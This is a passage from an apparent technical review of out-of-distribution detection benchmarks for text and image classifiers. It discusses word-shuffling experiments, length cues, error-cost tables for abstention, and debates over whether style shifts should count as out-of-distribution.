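| Antonym | The second sentence repeats the first with a word replaced by its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentence pairs that require reasoning about numbers | 0.275 | 0.758 | 0.997 |

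The length-mismatch test has the most obvious cue. Five copies of the phrase add ten occurrences of "true" to every OOD text, so the oracle can separate the sets perfectly with little more than one large weight. Perplexity still ranks the two sets in the wrong order, because the repetition lowers a text's average surprise.

MSP is close to chance on the same test, for a different reason. The added phrase doesn't affect whether the second sentence follows from the first, so there is no particular reason to expect the classifier's confidence to drop.

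A cue that is obvious to a word counter can thus mislead one detector and leave another unaffected.

Repetition doesn't explain every result in the table. HANS also pairs sentences that share most of their words, yet perplexity reaches 0.983 on it. HANS's template sentences are presumably odd enough to outweigh the effect of repetition, which would mean that a detector's response depends on the balance between several properties of the text.

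The oracle's score of 0.984 on spelling errors is also strange. Most random misspellings in the held-out texts would never have appeared in its training texts, so a bag of words should have trouble using them. Some other difference in how the two sets were prepared may explain the score, but the paper doesn't examine this. Even rule-based edits need to be checked for unintended changes.

### Shuffling words between headlines

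Baran and colleagues scrambled the sentences in their data while keeping the vocabulary and length the same. They pooled all the words in each category of news headlines and redistributed them at random among the headlines, keeping the number of words in each. For example, "Senate delays vote on budget" and "Governor signs new school law" might become "Governor budget new on law" and "signs school Senate vote delays".

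Shuffling words between headlines changes the words in each headline but keeps its length and its category's overall vocabulary. This matches lengths exactly without discarding any texts.

The detectors had to tell these headlines from intact ID headlines. The table gives results for five of the eight detectors, all applied to a RoBERTa classifier trained on seven news categories.

| Detector | Intact headlines, unseen categories | Shuffled headlines, known categories | Shuffled headlines, unseen categories |
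|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.742 | 0.590 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.601 | 0.849 |
| DICE | 0.582 | 0.512 | 0.604 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.887 |
| ViM | 0.799 | 0.607 | 0.861 |

Across all eight detectors, the AUROC for shuffled headlines from known categories ranged from 0.506 to 0.676, although a person would see at once that these headlines are gibberish. Shuffling made headlines from unseen categories easier to detect for every detector, so word order and context have some influence. But the category of the words mattered more than whether they formed a sentence.

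Baran and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models still tend to behave like bag-of-words models in text classification. In earlier work, *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) found that on many language-understanding tasks, BERT-based classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions after the input words were randomly shuffled. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically on MNLI, and the model kept its prediction in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. MSP is that confidence, so it would not flag most of those texts as unusual.

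The same paper found that models trained on sentences with scrambled word order do nearly as well as the best models trained normally, so fine-tuning on such tasks gives a classifier little reason to use word order. The conclusion about bags of words may apply more to classifiers fine-tuned this way, and to the detectors built on them, than to language models in general. Baran and colleagues didn't test perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it and would probably rise sharply on shuffled headlines.

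The experiment also can't separate the effect of word order from that of word combinations. "Senate" and "budget" may occur together in a real headline and be in different ones after the shuffle. Shuffling words within each headline would keep the combinations and change only the order. Comparing the two kinds of shuffling would show how much order and combinations each contribute.

A headline made of random words from the politics category still contains good evidence for "politics", and the classifier may well label it correctly. If OOD means "belongs to no known class", it is defensible for the detector to accept the headline. But Baran and colleagues argue that a business wouldn't want its system to process such a text at all.

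### Holding out a whole dataset

Lee and Kang change how the detector is fitted instead of changing the data, and all their experiments use images. They call the gap described earlier, between a detector's score on the OOD dataset used to fit it and its score on an unseen one, "inflation". They gave the detector each image's distances to all the known classes in two forms. One kept the distances in class order, so the detector could learn that a particular OOD dataset lies near, say, one kind of animal. The other sorted the same distances by size, which removed the information about which class each belonged to. With ImageNet as the ID set, the inflation was 0.083 with the class order and 0.031 without it. With CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 and 0.068. In a network with 13 summary features as input, raising the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 increased the score on the OOD dataset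 used for fitting but not on the unseen one. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset produced no inflation. The experiment links much of the apparent gain to recognising particular datasets, at least for detectors fitted on OOD images. It doesn't show that a detector fitted only to ID texts has the same problem, since such a detector has no OOD dataset to memorise.

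## Arguments about what easily separated pairs can test

Critics and defenders of different-source pairs mostly agree that simple cues can separate the two datasets. They disagree about whether a detector should reject a text just because it comes from a new source, and about how often a deployed classifier receives text meant for another task.

### The case for testing only changes in meaning

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that detecting a change is worthwhile only when the change affects what the classifier is supposed to recognise. A good classifier should cope with a new camera or a different kind of image compression, so a detector that flags such changes works against that goal. They write about image classifiers, but their reasoning also applies to text.

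What counts as a change in meaning depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an unusual input for a program that classifies scenes, but a program that identifies objects should still recognise the bed. A restaurant review doesn't fit the categories of a program that sorts film reviews by genre, but a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative should still be able to label it.

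To show how easy the usual benchmarks are, Ahmed and Courville built a detector using only pixel values. For each colour channel, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The detector flags images whose pixel values are improbable under these mixtures. They then tested the detector by treating each CIFAR-10 class in turn as out-of-distribution and training on the other nine.

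| OOD images (CIFAR-10 as ID set) | Average precision of the pixel detector |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN | 99.21% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten runs | 11.17% |

Average precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, averaged over thresholds. A random detector scores the share of OOD images in the test, which is 10% when one of ten equally sized classes is OOD. The pixel detector is therefore close to chance on held-out classes, and it is almost perfect on four of the five other datasets.

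The mixture fails on cropped LSUN because most of those images are patches of uniform colour and texture. Their pixel values lie near the middle of the CIFAR-10 range and vary less, so the mixture scores them as normal. The two-sided length rule fails on SST-2→SNLI for the same reason. An even simpler score, the amount of edge in an image, reaches about 87.5% on cropped LSUN.

TinyImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Part of the pixel detector's near-perfect score there comes from flagging animals that the classifier was trained to recognise.

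The appendix with these results shows that a trivial detector can pass the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that published detectors work the same way. MSP averages 34.92% on the held-out classes, well above both chance and the pixel detector, so it must use something more than pixel values. Held-out classes also have their own cues. Ahmed and Courville point out that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in their hands and race cars on tracks. They recommend holding out each class in turn, so that one lucky split can't favour a detector that relies on such cues.

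They allow that different-source pairs might serve as a very preliminary check of reliability, since a detector that fails on such a pair has a serious problem. For example, MSP accepts 70% of the OOD texts as in-distribution when SST-2 is the ID set.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a similar result, also on images. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects a change of style almost perfectly, and leading detectors often flag familiar classes in a new style as OOD. The paper therefore includes such images in the test as ID examples.

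For text, this would mean testing an SST-2 classifier with film reviews from both SST-2 and IMDB as the ID texts and newsgroup posts as the only OOD texts. If log-length has a standard deviation of 0.6 in IMDB, a rule that flags long texts separates newsgroup posts from IMDB reviews with an AUROC of only about 0.58. With half the ID texts from each review set, the rule's overall AUROC would drop from 0.99 to about 0.79.

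### Whether people send text meant for another task

Arora and colleagues leave out dataset pairs such as sentiment reviews versus sentence pairs for judging implication. They call this kind of difference "task shift" and argue that it is unlikely in practice because users usually know what a system is for. They offer no usage data to support this assumption.

It is reasonable to assume that people using a system with a visible purpose will rarely submit text from an unrelated task. Someone using a flight-booking assistant may ask for a meal voucher, which the assistant may not support, but is unlikely to paste in a newsgroup post about encryption. The rarer such texts are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each one. If one text in 1,000 comes from another task, a detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution texts will flag about 50 ordinary texts for each foreign one. On an easily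 separated pair, the two sets of scores barely overlap, so a developer can avoid most of these false alarms by loosening the threshold.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT became common after Arora and colleagues published their paper in 2021. People send them code, poems, contracts and film reviews, so input from "another task" is routine. This doesn't necessarily make a detector useful, because an assistant is supposed to handle all of these. It has no fixed list of classes, which makes it hard to say which texts are unfamiliar.

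The assumption is weaker for the small classifiers that developers often place behind an assistant, for example to filter toxic messages or send requests to the right model. Users may not know such a classifier exists, so they can't tailor their text to it. A toxicity filter trained on tweets could easily receive a legal contract or a page of code. For these classifiers, different-source pairs resemble real use more closely than Arora and colleagues suggest, although how closely depends on the traffic each classifier receives.

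### The case for rejecting anything unfamiliar

Uppaal and colleagues defend flagging text from other domains, mainly for high-risk uses. They contrast it with selective prediction, in which a classifier labels as many texts as it can while staying accurate and abstains only when its confidence is low. They acknowledge that rejecting all OOD text is more cautious and count this as a limitation, but consider it reasonable in finance or medicine, where an expert can examine the unusual cases.

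Chen and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers cannot know in advance whether unfamiliar text will differ in class, style or both, so a detector should catch every kind. They therefore combine an untuned model with a fine-tuned one in GNOME. They concede that no single method can be expected to handle arbitrary OOD data without some assumption about the type of shift, and suggest that a developer who knows the type could weight the two models accordingly.

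Their results on the standard suite fit this view. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID set, the untuned detector is nearly perfect, from which they infer that background shift dominates there. With SST-2 as the ID set, a detector trained with the margin loss does better than the untuned one, which they take as a sign that both kinds of shift matter. This reasoning is plausible but indirect, because it relies on the detectors' scores to establish what the pairs test.

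Arora and colleagues argue that abstaining can matter more than adapting to a new domain in safety-critical uses such as healthcare, where a wrong answer does more harm. They object to dataset pairs drawn from different tasks, not to background shift as such.

Rejecting text out of caution can also harm the people who wrote it. Arora and colleagues describe a toxicity classifier whose accuracy was 34.2% below its average on comments mentioning the demographic group it served worst. Detecting such comments could help a developer treat them with more care, but Arora and colleagues warn that someone could use the same detector to discriminate. A detector that rejects unusual style could likewise turn away people who write in a dialect missing from the training data.

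### Testing both sides against accuracy

Chen and colleagues argue for rejecting background-shifted text because a classifier's accuracy tends to drop significantly on it. Arora and colleagues measured this drop for 12 pairs in which the task stays the same.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −c, and abstaining scores 0. A classifier with accuracy a scores a − c(1 − a) per text on average, so abstaining is better when c is greater than a/(1 − a). Rejecting the new dataset while still answering the original one therefore makes sense only if c is between the two datasets' values of a/(1 − a). The last column gives this range.

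| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on own data | Accuracy on other set | Error costs at which rejecting only the other set pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8% | 92.0% | 11.5 to 15.1 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8% | 94.4% | None |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 95.5% | 89.2% | 8.3 to 21.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 95.5% | 95.4% | 20.7 to 21.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2% | 88.9% | 8.0 to 54.6 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 98.2% | 93.2% | 13.7 to 54.6 |
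| SNLI | RTE | 90.1% | 67.5% | 2.1 to 9.1 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 90.1% | 77.9% | 3.5 to 9.1 |
| RTE | SNLI | 75.1% | 82.0% | None |
| RTE | MNLI | 75.1% | 77.3% | None |
| MNLI | SNLI | 84.8% | 80.4% | 4.1 to 5.6 |
| MNLI | RTE | 84.8% | 76.5% | 3.3 to 5.6 |

The claim that accuracy drops holds for about half of the pairs. Accuracy falls by five points or more on six pairs, barely changes or falls slightly on three, and rises on three. A classifier trained on SST-2 does slightly better on Yelp than on its own data, so anyone willing to trust it on film reviews should also trust it on business reviews. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would discard about 17 correct answers for each error avoided.

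The SNLI classifier's accuracy falls by 22.6 points on RTE, where abstaining helps in many settings. But two-thirds of its answers on RTE are still correct, so abstaining is better only if an error does more than about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. The true drop may be larger, because Arora and colleagues merged SNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels when scoring RTE, which has only two labels, and this can only turn errors into correct answers.

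Merging labels may also explain part of the RTE classifier's gain on SNLI. If SNLI's three classes are about equally common, a program that always answers "not entailed" would score about 67%.

The wrong detector can get the higher benchmark score. On SST-2→Yelp, perplexity has a far higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability (MSP), but MSP scores low mostly because the classifier is usually right on Yelp and so stays confident.

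*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a paper on images, objects to this kind of test because a correct label on a shifted input can be a coincidence. It argues that a detector should still flag inputs on which the model isn't reliable. A rough calculation suggests that this objection is strong for SNLI→RTE and weak for SST-2→Yelp. Suppose a two-class classifier either answers correctly on good grounds or guesses at random. An accuracy of 67.5% on RTE would then mean good grounds for 35% of texts and a lucky guess for 32.5%, so almost half of the correct answers would be luck. On Yelp, about 6% of the correct answers would be luck.

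### Which texts each side would reject

According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the mainstream view is that only new classes are OOD, though some researchers include changes of style because these changes reduce accuracy. A third position, called failure detection, is that a detector should flag any input the classifier gets wrong.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) argues for this third position. Most papers on OOD detection say they aim to prevent a classifier's errors, but then test whether the detector can identify which dataset an image came from. The 2022 paper argues that researchers should therefore score detectors on how well they detect those errors. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, describes a gradual move in this direction.

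*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) explains that a detector of new classes should accept every style-shifted example of a known class, while a detector of classifier failures should accept only those that the classifier labels correctly. The table applies these rules to text, using the accuracies above. Each cell gives the number of texts out of 1,000 that a perfect detector should flag.

| Texts | Flag anything from a new source | Flag only new classes | Flag only errors |
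|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, SST-2 classifier | 1,000 | 0 | 56 |
| RTE sentence pairs, SNLI classifier | 1,000 | 0 | 325 |
| Newsgroup posts, SST-2 classifier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The disagreement about what to reject applies only to the first two rows, where the classes stay the same. A high AUROC on these pairs is good under the first rule and bad under the second.

All three rules reject the newsgroup posts if we accept that a post has no sentiment class, which is debatable because a complaint about a broken modem is arguably negative. For pairs like this one, critics and defenders disagree about whether the test is useful. Ahmed and Courville think such a test is too easy to show whether a detector recognises new classes, and Arora and colleagues think the situation is too rare to matter. Neither argument implies that a detector should accept the posts.

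Accuracy can't settle this second dispute, because any sentiment label for a post from another task counts as wrong. A count of how often deployed classifiers receive such text would help, as would a comparison with a trivial detector fitted only to in-distribution texts.

### Grading examples by how far they have shifted

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose replacing the binary split between ID and OOD with separate measures of how far each image has shifted in meaning and in style. They compare the problem with a binary split to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. An "African bush elephant" has a different label from an "African elephant", but calling it unfamiliar seems arbitrary.

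Their method uses CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. They write captions that combine an object with a style, then change only the object or only the style. They use these captions to learn a rotation of the embedding, after which half of its numbers represent meaning and the other half represent style. They measure the shift in meaning as the distance between a test image and a near neighbour among the ID images, using only the meaning half, and measure the shift in style the same way with the style half.

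With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, one study sorted about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into a grid of eight levels of shift in meaning by eight levels of shift in style. It ran eight detectors on the groups that contained enough images. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the smallest and largest shifts in meaning. Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly changed, which suggests that they respond to something other than meaning.

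Style mattered less than meaning in these photographs, whose styles resemble those of the ID set, and seven of the eight detectors did worse as the style shifted further. In a second set of images, which Long and colleagues generated in 51 styles such as watercolour and papercut, five of the eight did better as the style shifted further. The Mahalanobis detector lost about 2.0 points of AUROC for each level of style shift on the photographs but gained about 2.9 on the generated images. They suspect that mild changes in style make the meaning harder to extract, while drastic changes make the style itself look unfamiliar. A single AUROC on one dataset pair would not have shown this reversal.

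The grid also shows why the two effects are hard to separate in natural datasets. Only 898 images combine the largest change in meaning with the smallest change in style, and none have the reverse combination.

The separation of meaning from style is imperfect. CLIP still identifies the right ImageNet class 7.3% of the time using only the style half of the embedding, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The measurements also depend on CLIP's embeddings, and a detector may respond to details that those embeddings don't capture.

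Grading removes the need to decide where OOD begins, but it doesn't settle the dispute over style. Long and colleagues rate a detector higher if it responds strongly to meaning and weakly to style, which is Ahmed and Courville's position. Someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues could use the same grid and prefer a detector that responds to both.

A text benchmark that varied meaning and style independently would need an encoder that separates them from each other, and probably from length too. Arora and colleagues have already varied one kind of shift at a time, by appending more unrelated words or withholding more classes. On a full grid of meaning and style shifts, SST-2→20 Newsgroups would be near the far end for both, so its score could not show which one a detector responds to.

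### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* criticises the detectors rather than the benchmarks. Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and confidence scores measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither directly measures whether the input came from another distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

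In an easily separated pair, the two datasets often differ both in distribution and in their features. Newsgroup posts, for example, come from a different distribution than film reviews, and their features lie far from those of film reviews even in an untuned model. A high score on such a pair can't show whether the detector would still work on texts that differ in only one of these ways.

The paper extends the criticism to methods that score an input by its estimated probability, such as perplexity. Deciding whether an input is OOD requires comparing its probability among OOD inputs with its probability among ID inputs, and a model of the ID data estimates only the second. The paper illustrates this with ID data from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data from an equally wide one centred on 2. An accurate model of the ID data flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC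 of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only large values and reaches about 0.92. Choosing between these models is like the earlier choice between a two-sided and a one-sided length rule, and again a developer with only ID data can't know which is better.

The paper advises researchers to choose deliberately between generalising to shifted data and detecting it, because training for one can harm the other. In one experiment, training an image classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on style-shifted images by more than 10%.

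Its experiment on text shows how easily the two goals get mixed up. The paper used confidence scores from the language model BART, trained on MNLI, to detect SNLI as OOD. FPR95 was above 0.95, which the paper counts as a failure. But SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, and the MNLI classifier that Arora and colleagues trained was right on 80.4% of SNLI's examples. If BART does about as well, someone who wanted the classifier to generalise would want it to accept most of SNLI. The paper's FPR95 of above 0.92 on QNLI is better evidence of a failure, because QNLI is a different task that pairs a question with a sentence that may contain the answer.
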